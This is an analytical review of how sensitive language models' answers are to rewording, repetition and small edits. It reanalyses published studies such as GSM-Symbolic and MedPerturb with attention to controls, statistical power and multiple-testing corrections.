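The repeated runs allow a rough estimate of run-to-run variation for GPT-4. If each question was scored all or nothing, the standard deviations of GPT-4's average scores imply that 2% to 11% of its scores on single questions changed between runs, depending on the test. This is far below 40%, so the effect of reversing the question probably exceeds run-to-run variation for GPT-4. There is no similar estimate for paraphrasing.

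Part of the effect comes from incomplete answers that don't contradict each other. Suppose a model lists A as correct and then lists only B as incorrect. The two answers are compatible, but with five options the score is 60%, because leaving C, D and E out of the second answer counts as marking them correct. A model that gives empty answers to both prompts scores 100%, and Ahn and Yin often got empty answers from the open models. The scores for weaker models may therefore partly measure how often they gave an incomplete answer or none.

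The reversed question is also harder. Adding a sentence explaining that incorrect options are the ones that differ from the correct ones reduced GPT-4's score on MATH, so some of the inconsistency came from difficulty with negation. That is a real weakness, but asking for the incorrect options changes the task as well as its wording.

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, combined rewording with social pressure. They asked a question and then repeated it five times in new words, each time with a preface such as "Think again" or "You are wrong". Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on mathematics questions fell from 81.6% to as low as 72.5% after "Think again", and from 80.4% to 50.0% after "You are wrong". Both conditions used rewordings, so the larger loss after "You are wrong" must come from the preface. No condition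 used rewordings alone. As a control, they repeated 500 questions to another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, without pressure, and its accuracy moved by at most 2.8 points, but they did not measure how many answers changed.

### A hundred runs of every question

Measuring the effect of wording on a single question takes many runs. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions 100 times under each of four prompts, at temperature 0. Two of the prompts differed only in whether they began with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question".

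On one question, GPT-4o's share of right answers was 61 points higher with one of these openings, and on another it was 63 points higher with the other opening. The researchers list the ten largest gaps in each direction, all of at least 22 points. These gaps mostly cancel, so the 20 questions together moved average accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with 3.6 if they had all favored the same opening. Over the whole test, the two openings did not differ significantly in how many questions GPT-4o usually answered correctly, though the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from 0 to 8 points.

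Meincke and colleagues picked these 20 questions after seeing the results, and their significance tests do not correct for this. Correcting for it changes little because they ran each prompt 100 times. The gap on a single question has a standard error of at most 7 points, so if the opening never mattered, the largest of 198 gaps would be about 19 points in each direction. Seventeen of the 20 gaps remain significant at a threshold 198 times as strict.

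With fewer runs, a list like this would be worthless. At ten runs per prompt, the standard error can reach 22 points. If the model had an even chance of answering each question correctly and the opening had no effect, the largest of 198 gaps would be about 60 points, as large as the most extreme gaps in the actual list. With one run per prompt, about half of such questions would go from right to wrong or the reverse, and a researcher could find many examples in which politeness appeared to matter. To check an effect found by such a search, a researcher can run the chosen questions again and use only the new answers.

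Even the gaps that remain are hard to interpret, because at temperature 0 repeats differ mainly where two tokens are nearly tied. A new opening could then change the token probabilities very little and still move the share of right answers by 60 points. The tests also assume that the 100 runs are independent, which may be wrong if the server processed many of them under the same conditions.

Another result from the same study may have more to do with scoring. When the instruction on how to format the answer was removed, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs fell by 8.6 points, but the share it got right in at least 51 runs fell by only 1.5 points. The 100-run standard is extremely sensitive to rare failures. If a scorer misreads 1% of responses, a question that the model always answers correctly will fail that standard 63% of the time.

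### Repeated prompts on newer models

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models chains of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", followed by a yes/no question about the people at the two ends of the chain. They made a second version by reversing some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffling their order. They also sent the original version twice. The table shows how often the two answers in each comparison agreed, for chains of 4 to 1,024 people.

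| Model | Original sent twice | Original and second version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 93.7% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after further training | 93.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 98.8% | 98.4% |

GPT-5 changed 14.3% of its answers between versions, but it also changed 6.3% when the prompt stayed the same. The 8-point difference is far more than chance would produce with 1,800 pairs of prompts. It proves that the second version changed the answer probabilities on some questions, because identical probabilities would have given identical flip rates. But Jiang and Zhai did not repeat the second version, so we cannot tell whether GPT-5 reversed its answers or only became less sure of them, a possibility they note. Some of the effect also comes from the order of the statements.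 For the GPT models, shuffling alone lowered agreement by 2.3 to 7.9 points compared with repeating the same prompt.

With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 was almost as consistent across versions as across repeats, and the difference of 0.4 points could easily be chance. It answered about 99% of the questions correctly, which leaves little room for change. On chains of 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort got 94.0% right in the original version and 65.0% in the second. With 200 pairs, that gap is about seven standard errors, so the model's accuracy still differed between versions on the longest puzzles, even with high reasoning effort. The researchers warn that these puzzles also differed in presentation, so length may not be the only cause.

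The two rows for Qwen3.5-9B show that a model's answers can become more consistent across repeats while depending more on the prompt. Before Jiang and Zhai trained the model with rewards for correct answers, its accuracy was only 55.6%, close to guessing, and a plain repeat changed 35% of its answers. Afterwards, a repeat changed only 6%, while the second version changed 27%. The gap between the two rates grew from 7.5 to 20.4 percentage points.

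Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, sorted changed answers into firm and undecided ones. They asked models whether statements of mathematical theorems were true, and selected the theorems that each model judged correctly in their standard wording. They then drew eight answers to each paraphrase at a temperature of 0.7. They called a change systematic (firm) if at most a quarter of the answers were right, and stochastic (undecided) if between one quarter and three quarters were right.

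Nearly all of the changes were systematic. The published percentages correspond to systematic changes on 17 of 48 theorems for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 of 47 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a stochastic change on one more theorem for each model. If the models had been evenly split on the paraphrases, a set of eight answers would have fallen in the stochastic range about 71% of the time, so even splits explain few of these changes.

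Faulty paraphrases could explain some of these changes, because a model that detects a false statement will reject it every time. In one category, Thomas and Thomas found that 7 of 15 paraphrases had turned a one-way implication into an "if and only if" claim. They removed paraphrases that most models failed, but this filter cannot catch errors that most models don't detect. The paper's opening example is also faulty because it presents √x > 0 and 0 ≤ √x as equivalent, although only the second holds when x is 0.

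The researchers also conclude that reasoning does not make a model immune to rewording, since DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 18.4% of the theorems it had judged correctly. This is weaker evidence than the results for the Claude models, because R1 answered each paraphrase only once and the researchers could not set its temperature. With about six paraphrases per theorem, a 3% chance of a random error on each would change the answer on about 17% of theorems even if wording had no effect.

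Sampling several answers to every wording, not just the original, gives a more complete comparison. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) did this with four models, including GPT-4o and Qwen-3 8B, on questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Each question had seven wordings, and each model answered each wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. Answers to different wordings disagreed more than answers to the same wording. The one exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it answered only about 1% of the questions correctly.

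The effect of wording was much larger in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tested models that use images to judge a robot's progress on an instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 over ten identical calls and 0.52 over paraphrases of the instruction. The variation between identical calls would account for only about 3% of the variance between paraphrases.

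### Changed answers and undecided models

Suppose a model's belief is the answer it gives nearly every time. A changed answer is then evidence of an unstable belief only if the model consistently gives one answer under the first wording and a conflicting answer under the second. The table shows three possible effects of rewording a yes/no question.

| Chance of "yes", wording A | Chance of "yes", wording B | Does the greedy answer change? | Sampled answers that differ between wordings | Sampled answers that differ between repeats |
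|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 48% | Yes | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 95% | 55% | No | 45.5% | 29.5% |
| 95% | 5% | Yes | 90.5% | 9.5% |

If the probability of an answer is 52% under one wording and 48% under another, the model was undecided both times, and no belief changed. A fall from 95% to 55% is a real effect of wording, but the model has become less confident without adopting the opposite answer. Of these three cases, only a fall from 95% to 5% is a reversal. Lunardi and colleagues used greedy decoding, so their results cannot distinguish such reversals from near ties.

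The distinction is easy to make when a model's probabilities are available. In another experiment, Fluri and colleagues used a small language model that estimates from the facts of a court case whether someone's human rights were violated. When they paraphrased one fact at random, the verdict changed only when the original probability was close to 50%. They then paraphrased the fact to which the model gave the most weight. This changed half of the "no violation" verdicts but only 7% of the "violation" verdicts. The difference suggests that the paraphrases pushed the model toward finding a violation and did not just break ties at random.

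Otherwise the tester has to run both prompts repeatedly, and a few runs of each are not enough for a search through many questions. If a model is evenly split between two answers under both wordings, three runs of each will give one answer every time for the first wording and the other answer every time for the second about once in 32 tries. A search through 1,000 such questions would therefore find about 31 apparent reversals. With ten runs of each wording, a unanimous reversal would occur by chance less than once in 500,000 tries, so it is convincing even in a large search. Someone still has to read the two wordings, because a paraphrase that changes the question's meaning could also reverse the answers.

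## Re-testing two published findings with proper controls

Two influential findings about edited prompts became much weaker when other researchers reanalyzed them with controls the original studies lacked. One concerns school math problems with new names and numbers, and the other medical cases with small changes to the description of the patient.

### School mathematics with new names and numbers

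In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K and generated 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. This gave them 50 new test sets, each containing one variant of every original problem. They tested 25 models, nearly all with greedy decoding.

Most models did better on the original problems than on the variants. Gemma2-9B, for example, solved 87% of the originals and an average of 79.1% of the variants. The researchers suggested that some of the originals had leaked into the models' training data. They also hypothesized that current models cannot reason logically and instead try to copy reasoning steps from their training data.

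Changing the numbers in a question changes the correct answer, so most of this effect is not prompt sensitivity. Changing only the names comes closer to testing prompt sensitivity, and when only the names changed, the original scores were much nearer the middle of the variants' scores.

#### A test that treats one score as exact

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to check whether the drops were significant. For each model, the test compares the average score on the 50 sets of variants with the score on the originals, which it treats as a fixed number. For Gemma2-9B, the 50 scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so their average has a standard error of 3.0/√50, or 0.42 points. The 7.9-point gap is almost 19 times that standard error.

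But the 87% is a score on only 100 problems, and it would probably have been a few points higher or lower with other names and numbers in the same problems. If the originals are no easier than the variants, they can be treated as a 51st set, and a typical one of the 50 sets differs from the average by 3.0 points. The gap is 2.6 times that, which is still significant, but by a much smaller margin.

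Under the t-test, any gap above 0.28 standard deviations is significant. Even if the originals were just a 51st set, the gap would exceed that threshold about 78% of the time, so it is unsurprising that the paper found significant differences for nearly all the models it tested this way.

The correct threshold for a significant drop is about 2.03 standard deviations. The published results table appears to contain an error. In five pairs of models, the base model and its instruction-tuned version have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the variants, so one set of scores in each pair was probably copied from the other. This affects the largest drop in the table, from 50.0% to 25.6% for Gemma-7B. When other researchers reran that model, its score fell by only 0.3 points. If we leave out the five base models, 6 of the remaining 20 models have a significant drop.

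*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024), an early critique, also objected that the paper ignored the uncertainty of the original scores. It recommended a test that treats the originals and the variants as two separate samples of problems. That test overstates the uncertainty, because each variant shares its underlying problem with an original. For Gemma2-9B, it raises the standard error from 3.0 to 4.1 points, which leaves the 7.9-point gap just short of significance.

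#### The reply

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results would not be significant under the critique's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a model should solve a problem every time if it has truly understood it, whatever names appear in it, and fail every time otherwise, so it is wrong to treat each answer as the toss of a weighted coin. They add that extensive statistical testing would add little to the paper's main focus.

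This argument about individual problems is reasonable and doesn't need the t-test. The standard deviation of 3.0 points implies that, given two variants of the same problem, Gemma2-9B solved one and failed the other about 18% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figure is about 7%. But these differences don't show that the originals were easier than the variants, and the suspicion of leaked test questions depends on that.

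#### Resampling the problems

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the 25 models. They left out four OpenAI models because of cost and one Microsoft model because of technical problems. For each model, they fitted an equation of this form:

log-odds of a right answer = baseline for the problem + effect of being a variant

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a right answer. Each of the 100 problems has its own baseline, so each original is compared with its own variants. Statisticians call this a mixed model because it combines an effect common to all problems with baselines that vary randomly between them.

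The researchers then drew 100 problems at random, with replacement, from the original 100 and refitted the equation. They did this 2,000 times. If the variant effect keeps its sign in nearly all the fits, it doesn't depend on a few unusual problems. The p-value is twice the share of fits in which the sign reverses.

Eight of the 20 models had a p-value below 0.05, and all eight did worse on the variants. The table also shows the p-values corrected for testing 20 models, and the uncorrected p-values after adjusting for the larger numbers in the variants.

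| Model | Originals | Variants | p-value | Corrected for 20 models | Allowing for larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.250 | 0.239 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.432 | 0.013 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.025 | 0.432 | 0.207 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.026 | 0.432 | 0.013 |
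| Gemma-2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.030 | 0.443 | 0.081 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.042 | 0.588 | 0.046 |
| Gemma-7B, instruction-tuned | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.043 | 0.588 | 0.133 |

After the correction, only Phi-2 remains significant. The abstract gives the figure of eight, while the corrected p-values appear in an appendix table.

Some of the rerun scores differ from the published ones by more than 20 points. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the models or the prompt format may have changed slightly. But the largest differences are for base models whose published scores duplicate those of their instruction-tuned versions, so a copying error is a simpler explanation. For example, the original table lists 74.6% on the variants for both Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version, but in the rerun they scored 47.4% and 69.9%, respectively.

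#### Between 1 and 8 out of 20

Only one result remains significant after correction, but the other 19 models may still have performed differently on originals and variants. The correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, so it shows which individual models we can be confident about. It doesn't test whether models in general do worse on the variants. If none did, we would expect an average of one significant result among the 20 models before correction, and 0.5 significant drops.

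The test also has little power. The published gaps and p-values imply a standard error of about 3.5 points for a typical model, which makes the minimum detectable effect about 10 points. The largest drop would have to be about 11 points to be significant after the correction. If every model truly lost 5 points on the variants, each would have about a 30% chance of a significant result before correction, so about six of the 20 would reach significance.

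The actual results look much like this. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average loss was 5.3 points. But all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to contain unusually easy numbers, nearly every model would score higher on them, so the 19 drops are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. A better test needs more original problems, because adding variants of the same 100 would not fix this.

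Omitting OpenAI's models matters less than it may seem, because none of their score changes in the original table is significant when we treat the original score as a 51st set. GPT-4o lost 0.1 points, GPT-4o mini and o1-preview each lost 3.3, and o1-mini gained 1.5.

#### Larger numbers in the variants

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the lengths of the answers and concluded that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues compared the numbers in the problems and found a clear shift toward larger ones. The ICLR Blogposts critique had already pointed out one example, a problem about a child's toys. The original has 62 toys but the variants have between 100 and 500, so the method could never have generated the original.

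To separate arithmetic from other difficulties, Długosz and colleagues summed the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in each problem, so that each additional digit adds about one, and included this total in their equation. Four of the eight models were significantly less accurate when the total was higher, and the variant effect was no longer significant for four models.

However, an effect can lose significance even when the controls explain only a small part of it. Measured in log-odds, the variant effect shrank by about half for Phi-3.5-mini and by 40% for Mistral, but only by about a fifth for the two Gemma models that lost significance. Gemma-2B lost significance, with its p-value rising from 0.030 to 0.081, mainly because it had already been close to the threshold. Phi-2's effect also shrank by about a fifth but remained highly significant.

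For Gemma2-9B, both papers suggest that arithmetic was not the main problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in the instruction-tuned version's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. With four equations per problem, this difference would lower the model's accuracy by slightly more than two points. In the rerun, larger numbers did not significantly reduce the base model's accuracy.

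Długosz and colleagues also gave the eight models four other prompts, with different layouts for the worked examples, and used the results to identify a distinct weakness in each model. This part of the study is less convincing. They had chosen the models for their large drops, so the drops were likely to be smaller on a second test whatever the prompt. Gemma-2-9B's drop shrank from 7.9 points to 5.5 with one of the new prompts and was no longer significant, but that 2.4-point change is well within the noise.

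The results for Phi-2 are clearer. With the original prompt, it lost 20 points on the variants, but it gained 4 when the prompt asked for a short program, which a computer then ran. Arithmetic may therefore explain more of its drop than the adjustment for large numbers suggests. Phi-2 also left many questions unanswered with the original prompt, so part of the drop may be unrelated to mathematics.

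#### Newer models and irrelevant remarks

The drop is smaller in newer models, and some of it may come from rewording alone. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) ran models such as Grok 3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 at least five times on every problem. Accuracy was an average of 2.1 points lower on the GSM-Symbolic problems than on GSM8K, over 13 combinations of model and settings. It fell by 1.1 points when the problems were only paraphrased, with the same facts and numbers.

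Chance cannot explain the most dramatic result in the original paper. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to the problems, such as a note that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. But some of these remarks may have changed the task, since a reader could reasonably conclude that the small kiwis should not count.

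*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original problems with remarks are not public, so the study used 945 new ones written by Claude. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the remarks irrelevant, and on those problems the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which was not significant. A sample of 117 problems could miss a loss of a few points but is large enough to detect a loss of 30. However, GPT-5.5 may have kept mostly the remarks that language models easily ignore.

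### Medical cases with a different patient

A common way to test a model for bias is to change one detail in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and see whether the answer changes. Because almost any change in the text can alter the answer, *Compared to What?* compares the effect of such edits with the effect of paraphrasing the prompt.

The researchers took 919 questions about diagnosis from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and left out those in which gender was clinically relevant. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed its answer on 14.9% of questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and on 14.1% when they instead paraphrased one sentence. The similar rates suggest that nearly all of the answers that changed with gender could have changed after any small edit, and that the 14.9% figure alone overstates how often the model's diagnosis depends on gender.

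The difference of 0.8 points has a standard error of about 1.3, so it is compatible with zero but also with a true difference of about 3 points. A larger, 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. This 1.4-point difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.038). The experiment did not include repeat runs of the unchanged questions, so we can't tell how many of these changes were run-to-run variation.

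#### Making a fair paraphrase

A paraphrase baseline is fair only if the paraphrase changes about as much text as the edit under study. When the researchers increased the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. A one-word gender swap would therefore look harmless when compared with a complete rewrite.

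To avoid this, they had GPT-5.2 write a separate paraphrase for every edit and told it how many tokens to change. It had up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target. This worked for 98% of the gender edits. Edits that rewrote the patient's whole message in another style were much harder to match, and most of those paraphrases changed too little. A paraphrase that changes too little makes the edit look more influential by comparison, so these mismatches cannot explain why an edit failed to stand out.

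A paraphrase can also change the meaning of a medical case, and the researchers acknowledge that no rewording is guaranteed to preserve it. In one example they present as a successful match, a "somewhat intense" ache became a "fairly intense" one, which could make a doctor slightly more concerned. Such changes would make the baseline too high and real effects harder to detect.

#### Five of 120 tests

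The main reanalysis concerns MedPerturb, a 2025 study that concluded that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. It uses 100 patient descriptions, some from summaries of cancer cases and others from a medical forum on Reddit. For each description, a model answers whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they need resources such as laboratory tests.

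The researchers tested four edits on two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Two edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, one added uncertain phrases such as "I think", and one made the language more colorful with exclamations and words like "really". They used three medical questions and five ways of measuring change, for a total of 120 tests. After correction, only five tests showed a significant difference from the matched paraphrases. All five were for colorful language on the smaller model, and they covered two of the three questions.

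At the corrected threshold, chance alone would produce about 0.5 significant results on average, so the effect of colorful language is probably real. Its flip rate on whether the patient could manage at home was 17 percentage points higher than that of the paraphrases. The other 115 results are weaker evidence of no effect than they may seem, because 72 of the 120 tests used the flip rate or one of two measures of agreement between yes/no answers. In the researchers' simulations, such measures rarely detected moderate effects in samples of 100. On one question, the smaller model answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 patients, so there was almost no variation to measure.

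The other two measures compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly and detect changes much better. Four of their 48 tests were significant.

When the researchers instead used an added fixed sentence as the control ("A family member came with me to the appointment"), several effects of writing style became significant, even on the larger model, but the gender edits still had no significant effect. Matched paraphrases are the better control for the style edits because those edits changed far more text than the added sentence did.

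#### Repeats and paraphrases as controls

In a separate analysis, the researchers compared the same edits with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt. At a temperature of 0.7, they sampled ten answers to each original prompt and ten to each edited one. For every patient, they measured how much the share of "yes" answers differed between the two sets of answers, using a standard measure of distance between distributions, and averaged the results over the 100 patients.

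To find out how large this average would be by chance, they shuffled each patient's 20 answers between the two groups 10,000 times, as in the test Rauba and colleagues proposed. Patients whose 20 answers all agreed contributed nothing, which left 7 to 80 informative patients out of 100, depending on the edit, question and model.

In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than sampling noise would. In 12 of those 14, it did not change them significantly more than a paraphrase did. The table shows the number of medical questions, out of three, on which each edit exceeded each control. For the paraphrase control, it counts a question if any of the five measures was significant.

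| Edit | Exceeded repeats, 8B model | Exceeded repeats, 70B model | Exceeded paraphrases, 8B model | Exceeded paraphrases, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped gender | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Removed gender | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain language | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Colorful language | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

If an edit changes the answers more than repeated runs of the same prompt do, the new text has changed the model's answer probabilities, but any other new text might have done the same. To attribute the effect to the edit's meaning, a study also needs to test paraphrases, which change the wording but keep the meaning, and so control for the model's general sensitivity to wording.

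The results for swapped gender also show that an effect can exceed the noise floor without being large. On whether the patient could manage at home, the swap changed the two models' answers by almost the same amount. The change was significant only for the larger model, whose answers varied by chance less than half as much as the smaller model's.

The researchers caution that the change of control is not the only reason the number of combinations fell from 14 to two. The test against repeats used ten sampled answers per prompt, while the tests against paraphrases used either the probabilities of the next token or a majority vote over three answers. The test against repeats also required only that the edit have a detectable effect, while the tests against paraphrases required its effect to be larger than a paraphrase's, which is harder to show. The researchers did not try to determine how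 much each difference contributed. Sampling ten answers to every paraphrase as well would have allowed a direct comparison.

#### Can the method find a real effect?

A method that rarely finds effects might be too strict, so the researchers ran a positive control. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The flip rate was 84 points higher than with paraphrases for the smaller model and 96 points higher for the larger one. As a negative control, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. For the smaller model, one of the five measures was barely significant (p = 0.046), and the others were not significant. These checks show that the method detects very large effects and seldom raises false alarms, but they give little evidence of whether it can detect effects of a few points.

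A more informative test used 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias-in-Bios dataset, a much larger sample than in the medical tests. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models for each person's profession before and after swapping the gender in the text, and recorded the direction of the change as well as its size. Changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, with a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰.

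The bias is real and consistent, but it rarely changed the answers in this task. A shift of 0.5 would reduce an undecided model's probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%, but these models were usually almost certain of the profession. For the larger model, the flip rate was only 0.7 points higher than with paraphrases.

This result also shows a weakness in the medical tests, which compared only the sizes of the changes. If a gender swap always lowered the probability of a referral by 5 points, and paraphrases changed it by 5 points in either direction, these tests would find no difference between them. But only the gender swap would disadvantage the same group every time. A study of bias therefore also needs to test the direction of the changes.

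#### Two other studies of discrimination

Q-Pain, a 2021 study, found that GPT-2 Large, an early language model, was more likely to deny pain treatment to some racial groups, especially Asian men. In a repeat of the study with 50 medical cases, 5 of 28 comparisons between groups were significant after correction, compared with 7 in the original. For 4 of those 5, paraphrasing the case also had a significant effect.

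This makes it doubtful that race caused the differences but doesn't rule it out. Two effects can both be significant and still differ in size, so the useful test is to compare them directly. The researchers did this for two racial comparisons. Changing a patient from white to Asian made GPT-2 significantly more likely to deny treatment than adding a neutral sentence did, but not more likely than a matched paraphrase did. They found no significant bias against Black or Asian patients in two Qwen3 models, but with only 50 cases, they could have missed a modest one.

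DiscrimEval contains 70 decisions about people, with each person's race, gender and age stated in the text. Its creators had reported discrimination by Claude 2.0. The researchers tested two Llama 3.1 models and compared the effects of 14 changes to the person with those of matched paraphrases. On the larger model, changing a white person into a Black person raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which would raise a probability of 50% to 73%. But none of the 14 changes differed significantly from the paraphrases on either model.

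The paper describes this as a reanalysis with different models, not a contradiction of the original result. It is also another comparison of only the size of the shifts, not their direction. An average shift of 1.00 over 70 decisions could come from a consistent preference or from a few large changes. Telling these apart would require testing whether the shifts mostly go in the same direction, and whether the shifts after paraphrasing do too.
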